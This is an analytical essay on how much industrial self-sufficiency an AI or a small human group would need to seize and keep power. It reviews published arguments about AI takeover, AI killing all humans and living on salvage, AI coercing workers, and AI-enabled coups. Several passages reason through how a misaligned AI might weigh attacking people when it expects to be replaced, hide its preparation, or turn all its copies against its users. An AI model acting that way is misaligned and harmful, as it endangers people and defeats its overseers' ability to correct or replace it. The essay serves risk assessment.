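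In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction, machinery, metals, vehicles, electronics, robots and data centres make up nearly two-thirds of output, so growth depends mainly on a fairly small core. But all the other industries produce the rest, and the tables don't distinguish between inputs that a plant can't run without and those it could drop, such as advertising. If someone marked which purchases were essential in each of the 398 industries, they could estimate the size of the smallest part of the economy that could survive alone, although the estimate would still miss bottlenecks inside each industry.

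The automated part of the economy can also become economically separate from the rest without being self-sufficient. A robot-run steelworks that buys its chips can grow very fast as long as somebody sells them. Most arguments for a separate automated economy concern this case, level 2 of self-sufficiency, which is far easier to achieve than surviving without suppliers.

**Weak links.** *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the most detailed case for slow growth. In its model, production needs many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so even unlimited output of some tasks yields only limited output overall. If making a motor takes ten hour-long tasks and machines speed up nine of them a hundredfold, the job still takes 1.09 hours, because the tenth task still takes an hour.

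They fitted the model to American data. They estimate that if no further tasks had been automated after 1950, nearly all the growth in business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened, even with existing machines still improving. In their projections, growth speeds up slowly for at least 75 years. Output is 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. It makes little difference over those 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or leave a few to people forever.

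Their paper is marked as very preliminary, and they estimated how many tasks machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT. They also base the pace of automation on the past, so output could rise much faster than in their simulations if AI suddenly made robots good at most manual work.

Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly the last human tasks will be automated, while Binder asks what happens after that, so Jones and Tonetti's estimates don't contradict the von Neumann calculation. An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) similarly wrote that Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

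Binder considers the case where some tasks can't be automated. If people still have to do one task in 20, he argues, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. He expects the economy to have automated the rest by then. This is the critics' formula with s at 0.95, but he considers a twentyfold increase plenty of room to grow.

Automating 95% of tasks is plenty for a country that can reassign millions of workers, but a group of 1,000 doing the other 5% could do the work of only 20,000 people. To run industries that now employ a million, the group would have to automate 99.9% of the tasks, and the remaining 0.1% would have to be work that its members could reach and learn to do.

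## What takeover and power-seizure scenarios assume

Stories in which an AI system or a small group takes over the world rely on assumptions about supply chains that are often unstated. After the takeover, someone or something has to keep the power on and replace worn-out machines. Since long before modern AI existed, writers on the future of AI have disagreed about how much of that work the winner could do alone.

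### Dreams of autarky

In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (2001) argues that futurists expect far too much independence from the worldwide division of labour. He suggests an evolutionary reason for the mistake. Our ancestors lived in small tribes that made nearly everything they used, so people still picture the future as a collection of self-contained units and forget how much of their wealth comes from trade between specialists.

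The essay discusses six popular ideas about the future, including space colonies, human-like AI and small factories that can build anything. In discussing the factories, Hanson put manufacturing at about 15% of GDP and the equipment for it at about 5%. Machines that control individual atoms would directly reduce only the equipment cost. To remove the other costs, a single device would also have to check its own products, manage its waste and recover from errors, which would take AI far beyond anything available in 2001.

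The idea closest to an AI takeover is a "local singularity", in which a small group improves its technology so quickly that it outgrows everyone else. This requires a field where progress depends only on earlier progress in that field and is enough to overpower the rest of the world. Hanson wrote that no technology had yet fitted this description. For instance, shrinking the circuits on chips keeps getting harder, and the industry can keep doing it only because a richer world can spend more on it.

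Hanson's predictions have a mixed record. As he expected, nobody has yet built a space colony or a factory that can make any product. But he also expected software to improve piece by piece long before anyone built a single program with broad common sense, and large language models are already much closer to such a program. They have made knowledge more self-contained, but not industry, since they still run on chips from one of the world's most specialised supply chains.

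Hanson accepts that autarky is physically possible but doubts whether anyone would choose it, given the expense. That is a good reason to expect ordinary companies to keep trading, but a group that wants to be safe from embargoes might accept the expense. An AI whose suppliers had all died would have to make everything itself.

### Swallowing the supply chain

In 2008 Hanson debated these questions online with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their posts. Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team introduced the computer mouse to the public in 1968. Engelbart planned to use computer tools to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. The team was years ahead of everyone else, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating the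 industry. Hanson's explanation is that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak, partly because it depended on other people's factories. A software team that buys its chips and electricity can't improve either. A group that made everything itself, or in Yudkowsky's phrase had swallowed its supply chain, could apply each improvement at every stage, and the gains would compound.

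He compared two machines sent back in time. A modern computer sent to 1950 wouldn't let its owner take over the world, because the owner couldn't make more of them. A "nanofactory", which would build products and copies of itself out of molecules, might let its owner do so if it came with a library of designs. He also described a laboratory that improves a battery by 50%. Today this would be a minor news story, because somebody would still have to build a factory to make the battery. If a country could rebuild all its equipment within minutes, the same discovery could cause a military crisis.

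Yudkowsky thought a group might develop self-copying machines gradually. A machine might make 25%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need one expensive chip from outside. If 25 countries were racing to build self-copying factories, none would suddenly become the only one with them. He also thought designers of molecular machines had underestimated how long debugging would take. His main claim was that small leads become more dangerous as groups make more of their own supply chains. AI increases this danger because it can also do research. If simulated researchers worked 10,000 times as fast as people, a 50-minute lead would be worth almost a year of human research.

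Hanson answered that each group could automate its own speciality and ship parts to the others, so automation doesn't have to bring production into one place. Yudkowsky pointed out that a typical computer did its own hard calculations, even though sending them to a distant specialised processor would have cost very little. This example is weaker now, because most people who use advanced AI send their requests to distant data centres full of specialised chips.

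They also disagreed about whether an AI with a decisive lead would trade. Yudkowsky supposed that a hostile AI that was the only one with nanotechnology might gain 10 units of whatever it valued by trading, and 1,000 by taking over. Hanson replied that people can make any technology winner-take-all by expecting one another to treat it that way, and asked why nanotechnology should be different. Yudkowsky's example avoids the supply problem by giving the AI nanotechnology at the start. An AI that still needed someone else's chips would lose its supply if it attacked the supplier, so it might gain less by taking over than by trading.

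### A population of AI that needs nobody

In her January 2026 essay *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra turns the old argument into something people can forecast. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots, power stations and factories, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This is level 4 of self-sufficiency, growing without trade.

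Just to avoid shutting down, the population would have to reach level 3, at which it can repair and eventually replace everything it relies on. It could then grow for a while without new industry by making its software more efficient, to run more copies on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, further growth would require more mines, fabs and power stations.

An AI system that could run a power station isn't self-sufficient under this definition if people still run the power stations. Cotra doubts that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the systems were capable enough. If some suppliers automated too slowly, AI companies could try to take over the work themselves. This seems plausible for data centres and chip design, but less so for the mines and chemical works further back in the supply chain,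 which are numerous, old and often well outside AI companies' expertise.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it will exist within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's scepticism comes largely from reporting on robots. Around 2020 he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots were still uncommon. The hardware had needed no major breakthrough. Lee doesn't know exactly why the robots didn't spread, but he suspects that repairs, human help and thin profits all played a part. He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot with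 all of a person's physical abilities to 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair.

Cotra asked whether Lee would trust a trend in which the output of good robots doubled every year. He agreed that manufacturing growth becomes fairly predictable once it starts, but did not agree that repairs do. A robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't economically viable, no matter how many a factory can make.

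Makers are on course to ship about 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026. If output doubled every year and no robot ever wore out, the total would pass one million in about four and a half years and 100 million in about eleven. If output tripled every year, reaching 100 million would take about seven and a half years. Cotra's ten years would therefore be enough for 100 million robots only if output more than doubled each year on average. Today's humanoids also can't yet do most of the work.

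Lee's other doubt is about know-how, such as what the vanished chip workers in his example knew. Cotra's first reply is that AI would already have learned it, which assumes that automating those workers' jobs is very profitable.

Lee isn't sure that the profits would be so large, since fabs have already automated most routine work and replacing the remaining staff might not make a fab run faster. Cotra expects the money to come from building more fabs, because a shortage of trained people slows that down. The interviewer, Clara Collier, asked about the thousands of less glamorous suppliers, which have less incentive to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do that work. Language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time, from very broad training, and she expects robots to learn physical jobs in a similar way.

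If she is right, no one would need to record every specialist's know-how, but learning by trial and error would still take time. If each wafer takes three months, a fab can complete only about 40 full rounds of learning in ten years, though each round could test hundreds of ideas. The AI would also have to learn many other industries, and a few of them might have to be running before the fab could run.

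### Thousands of workers or tens of millions

In Cotra's scenario, AI systems might need only a few thousand human workers to carry out their directions, long before they could do without people. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society by directing human workers, and that this would become possible a decade or more before robots could replace people entirely. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers across the world, because people would still have to do physical jobs such as climbing telephone poles and crawling under buildings.

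Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, so they don't clearly disagree about the current number, but they do disagree about how far it can fall while robots still need some human help.

Covering one post day and night takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so 4,000 people could fill about 950 posts. TSMC's Arizona site alone employs most of that number of people. If, for illustration, a supply chain had 10,000 essential sites and each needed five people on duty at all times, it would take 210,000 workers. Lee's point about geography matters because even if a robot does 99% of the work at a mine, someone may still have to live nearby to do the rest.

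The total also depends on what the AI wants to keep. A few hundred people could probably look after 10,000 accelerators, a solar farm and a warehouse of spares at one site until the spares ran out. Making new accelerators would require the whole supply chain, from quartz to packaging. Estimates of how many people it takes to "sustain AI" could therefore differ by a factor of a thousand if they don't specify which of these jobs they cover.

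Workers directed by an AI would also need food, housing and medical care, which other workers would have to provide. The workers could also refuse to cooperate. An AI could watch and threaten a few thousand people more easily than tens of millions, but each would be harder to replace. If only a dozen people could repair a plant's turbines, even with an AI's instructions, a strike by them could shut the plant down.

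### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed all humans in a world like today's would not survive. The grid would fail without its operators, the chips would eventually wear out, and much of the knowledge needed to replace them would have been lost with the engineers. This should matter to an AI with long-term goals, because it has to survive to pursue them. It might not matter to an AI without long-term goals, but such an AI would also have less reason to seek power.

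The AI could practise before acting to make sure it has the skills it needs. AI Impacts replies that people would notice an AI practising chipmaking or grid repair much more easily than they would notice it hiding its motives. This is a good argument that the AI would struggle to prepare secretly, but it is much weaker if companies automate their own fabs and power stations for profit, as Cotra expects, because the AI would then practise openly at their request.

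The AI could also persuade or force skilled people to work for it until it no longer needed them. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard because those people are scattered across the world and have different beliefs. But most of them wouldn't need persuading. A technician at a quartz mine, for example, works for wages and has little idea who uses the quartz. An AI that controlled enough companies or governments could keep the technician working by continuing to pay those wages.

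The argument also assumes that the AI has something to gain by waiting. Suppose an AI expects its developers to replace it soon and gives itself a 5% chance of achieving its goals if it does nothing. If it sees a 20% chance of rebuilding industry after killing everyone, attacking looks better, even though it would probably doom itself. An AI might also wrongly believe that it could manage alone. So the need for human workers gives a careful AI a reason not to kill everyone early, but doesn't guarantee that no AI would try.

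A commenter on the article complained that it never considers how the AI would try to solve these problems, and so misses obvious partial solutions. Writers who do consider this have suggested that the AI could use the human economy for as long as necessary, rely on salvage, or invent a kind of manufacturing that doesn't need a long supply chain.

### Using the human economy until it is no longer needed

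The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* that a superintelligent AI wouldn't have to build its own supply chain from scratch. The AI could run on existing computers, take control of existing machines, and use today's robots to build better robot factories until it was self-sufficient. The supplement reasons that humans built a technological civilisation from nothing, so a more intelligent system that began with all of today's industry should find it easier.

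The comparison with early humans leaves out the fact that their bodies could already repair and copy themselves using food, water and air, which gave them something close to full closure from the beginning. They lacked knowledge, whereas an AI in a data centre knows a great deal but can't replace a fan without help. Human history therefore shows that a species can build up industry from very little, but not that knowledge is the main thing it needs.

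The rest of the argument is more persuasive. It requires people to keep the economy running for as long as the AI needs them, either because they don't know what is happening or because they can't stop it. New rulers have often inherited a working economy. Stalin rose to power through an existing party and state, while other people ran the railways and supplied the army. Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical work.

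This route needs the least new technology, but the AI would have to stay hidden or in control for a long time. Binder estimates that even if AI could already do every job, today's economy would need several years to double its output, because most of the robots and automated factories would still have to be built. During those years, people could switch off power stations, destroy equipment or refuse to work, if they realised they had a reason to and could organise.

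### Living on salvage

Some people who write about AI risk think that even if everyone died, a single AI system as capable as a brilliant engineer could recover, starting with only one chip, a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots. The robots would collect more chips and panels from empty buildings. Each chip they found would run another copy of the AI, and damaged robots would provide parts for the others. The AI wouldn't have to make its own chips for many years.

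Critics object that the power grid would fail within days or weeks. That would shut down an AI in an ordinary data centre, but solar panels can work without a grid if someone rewires them. An H100 accelerator draws about 700 watts, so running one around the clock would take roughly ten household panels and some batteries. Running 10,000 of them would take about 100,000 panels, or a medium-sized solar farm. Once the batteries wore out, the AI could stop at night and restart in the morning.

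Robots look like a bigger weakness in these scenarios than electricity. The salvaged robots would have to repair one another before too many broke, and no one has yet shown a fleet that can do this. The world's industrial robots contain many precision gears and motors, but these were made for factory arms, so an AI would have to adapt them. Building crude new machines from salvaged motors might work better than maintaining humanoid robots.

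The factories would also deteriorate while the AI built up its capabilities. The molten metal in an aluminium smelter can freeze solid if the power is off for more than about five hours, and a chip factory's clean rooms would soon become contaminated. The AI would be left with damaged equipment, dead batteries and flooded mines. Guesses at how long rebuilding industry would then take run to hundreds or thousands of years.

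On the other hand, the AI wouldn't need to compete with anyone on price. A chipmaker today can't afford a warehouse full of slow electron-beam machines, but an AI with no customers or rivals could use them if they simplified its supply chain. Hanson's objection that autarky is too expensive doesn't apply here, because there would be nobody left to trade with.

Salvage therefore depends mainly on AI that needs few chips, robots that can maintain one another with improvised parts, and the absence of survivors able to interfere. If all three conditions held, the AI would have decades to rebuild. A planner could better judge how likely this is by watching whether a few dozen robots can keep themselves running for a year than by relying on any forecast of AI intelligence.

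### Molecular manufacturing

The remaining option is to replace the supply chain with machines that build things molecule by molecule. If such machines could copy themselves using sunlight and common elements, an AI would not need mines or fabs. Cotra treats this as a separate route to self-sufficient AI and thinks it is hard to rule out. Lee expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to find a way, but thinks it might need a wholly new approach that takes decades to develop.

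Bacteria show that very small machines can copy themselves from simple materials, but not that anyone can design machines that also make computers. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay by a computational physicist, describes what happened when researchers tried to take the first steps toward such machines.

In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, whose book on self-copying machines appeared in 2004, began leading an attempt to build a factory that could copy itself. They wanted to start by pressing carbon atoms into place on a diamond surface with a tiny tool, a method called mechanosynthesis. They then planned to build complex structures, run many tools in parallel and finally make the factory. They hoped to complete the first three stages by 2023 and to have factories on sale by 2030.

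Nearly all the published work was theoretical. In one paper, researchers simulated a tool that carried a pair of carbon atoms to the surface and then pulled away. Pulling away was the difficult part, because the atoms needed less energy to come off with the tool than to stay behind. The better of two tool designs failed to leave the atoms in place four times out of five. A later paper reported that placement succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation. The first study also found that two tools could fuse if they touched, which would be a serious problem in a factory with billions of them.

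Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It started in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond but got only a few blurred images of the surface. Without clear images, nobody could tell whether a tool had placed an atom correctly. The team then moved to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and managed to flip a tiny mechanical switch. According to the essay, the collaboration appears to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon atoms on diamond.

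This is weak evidence that molecular manufacturing is impossible, since the project was small and short of money. It is better evidence of the kind of obstacle an AI would face. The calculations were reasonable, but they didn't show how hard the surface would be to see. An AI could have done the theory faster and perhaps chosen silicon from the start, but it would still have needed microscopes, clean samples, and people or robots to prepare them, all of which come from the present economy.

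An AI that took this route would therefore start out as dependent as any other. Molecular manufacturing would help it only if the machines were possible, the AI could develop them with few enough experiments to finish before anyone stopped it, and the first versions worked outside a carefully controlled laboratory. A machine that needed pure chemicals to copy itself would still depend on a supply chain to provide them.

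### Groups that don't have to make everything

A thousand people cut off from the world would need to reach level 3, and nothing so far suggests they could do that for modern industry. If they could keep trading and controlled a government or a large company, they could leave the existing workers and suppliers in place and would need only enough cooperation to stay in power.

The main worry about such groups is that AI could reduce how much cooperation they need. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought make this case in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). In the past, anyone who seized a state needed the help of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse, but AI systems doing the same jobs might not refuse. The danger grows if leaders can make an institution's AI loyal to them personally, if someone can build hidden loyalties into AI that others use, or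 if only a few people have access to AI much stronger than everyone else's.

None of these dangers requires the group to make its own industrial parts, such as bearings. A president who replaced officials with loyal AI would still buy electricity from the same power companies and chips from the same foreign firms. In supply terms, the group would be at level 1 or 2.

Binder describes what could follow if robots replaced manual workers too. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some power over them. Rulers who live on oil revenue already need their people less and often ignore them. "Full automation could make every state a petrostate," he writes. A country with few people but a large automated industry could also overpower a more populous one. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times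 as much as its rival.

This goes further than a coup, because it requires robots that can do nearly all physical work and several years to build them, during which the ruler could keep trading. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in this build-up, and whether they could win the race to build industry with advanced AI even after losing the race to develop it. They also ask whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. A country that started with a quarter of world output and doubled every year would overtake the rest in about 19 months if the others stood still and nobody cut off its supplies.

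### How long suppliers could hold such a group back

Mass refusal to work has stopped a coup before. In March 1920, soldiers supporting Wolfgang Kapp occupied Berlin and declared a new German government. Officials refused to carry out its orders, and millions of workers went on strike, which left the capital without power, water or transport. The coup collapsed in less than a week.

AI in late 2026 could plausibly have done much of the paperwork that Kapp's officials refused to do, but it couldn't have kept Berlin's power stations running without workers on site. For now, physical workers are therefore better placed than office workers to resist a takeover, though a government with loyal police could still force some of them back to work.

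That advantage could disappear quickly once robots are good enough. Private utilities in the United States employ around 600,000 people. If robots that worked around the clock could each do the work of about four employees, 150,000 robots could replace them. Building that many humanoids would take about three years at the 2026 rate, but only five weeks at 1.5 million a year, which Denain and Rivière consider achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges. The calculation ignores travel, training and supplies, and today's robots couldn't do most of these jobs. But it suggests that utility workers' ability to stop a coup by striking depends more on how capable robots are than on how many exist. A ruler would only have to automate the services whose loss would bring the government down.

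Foreign suppliers have less immediate influence. Western sanctions have left many Russian firms without replacements for foreign machinery, but the government has stayed in power and continued its war. North Korea's rulers have survived decades of isolation, though their people have suffered enormously. An embargo can make a government poorer and its weapons worse without removing it. Embargoes are more likely to succeed against a group that is still building up its industry, because expanding takes far more new equipment than maintaining what it already has.

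How long a group could hold out depends on which supplier refuses. A city without electricity is in trouble within hours. A government whose chip supplier stops deliveries could run its existing AI from a large stockpile of chips for a decade or more, but it couldn't keep doubling its number of AI systems. Chip suppliers would therefore have the most influence if they refused before the group had stocked up, which would mean acting before its intentions were obvious.

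In the 2008 debate, Hanson gave another reason why dependence limits power. When companies need inputs from one another, suppliers share in the winner's gains, so no company gets as far ahead. A ruler who needed ASML's machines would have to share some of the profits with ASML, or at least avoid driving it out of business. But a supplier that profits from the arrangement has a reason to continue it. The Russian service firm that found Western spare parts for arms factories is a small example.

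A group that used AI to escape its dependence on people would depend on the AI instead. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup using AI would make it very easy for a misaligned AI, one with goals its users didn't intend, to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover, and they would have few people left to control it. The company that trained the AI might also have hidden access to it. Unlike soldiers and officials, who can disobey one at a time, thousands of copies of one AI system could all turn against the group at once.

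### Which scenarios need which level

The table sorts these scenarios by how much the winners would have to be able to make for themselves.

| Scenario | Level needed | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A group seizes a state or company that keeps trading | 1 or 2 | Workers and suppliers continue to cooperate |
| The group's state comes under embargo | 2 | It has stockpiles, smugglers or friendly suppliers |
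| AI rules while people keep working | 2 at most | People can't or don't organise against it |
| A group with AI is cut off for good | 2 until its stocks run out, then 3 | It has large stocks and doesn't try to grow |
| AI kills everyone and lives on salvage | 3 before the salvage runs out, then 4 to expand | Robots can maintain one another with improvised parts |
| AI invents molecular manufacturing | 4 | The machines are possible and need few experiments |
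| AI meets Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency | 4 | Robots and AI can do every essential job |

In the scenario where AI rules over humans, the AI would need little industrial capability of its own, because the human economy can already maintain itself and grow, and would supply what the AI could not produce.

The difficulty of rebuilding supply chains therefore protects people much better against extinction than against tyranny. An AI or a dictator could take control while other people still did most of the physical work. The new ruler could then spend years automating one industry after another, without having to hide the factories or finish before the stockpiles ran out.
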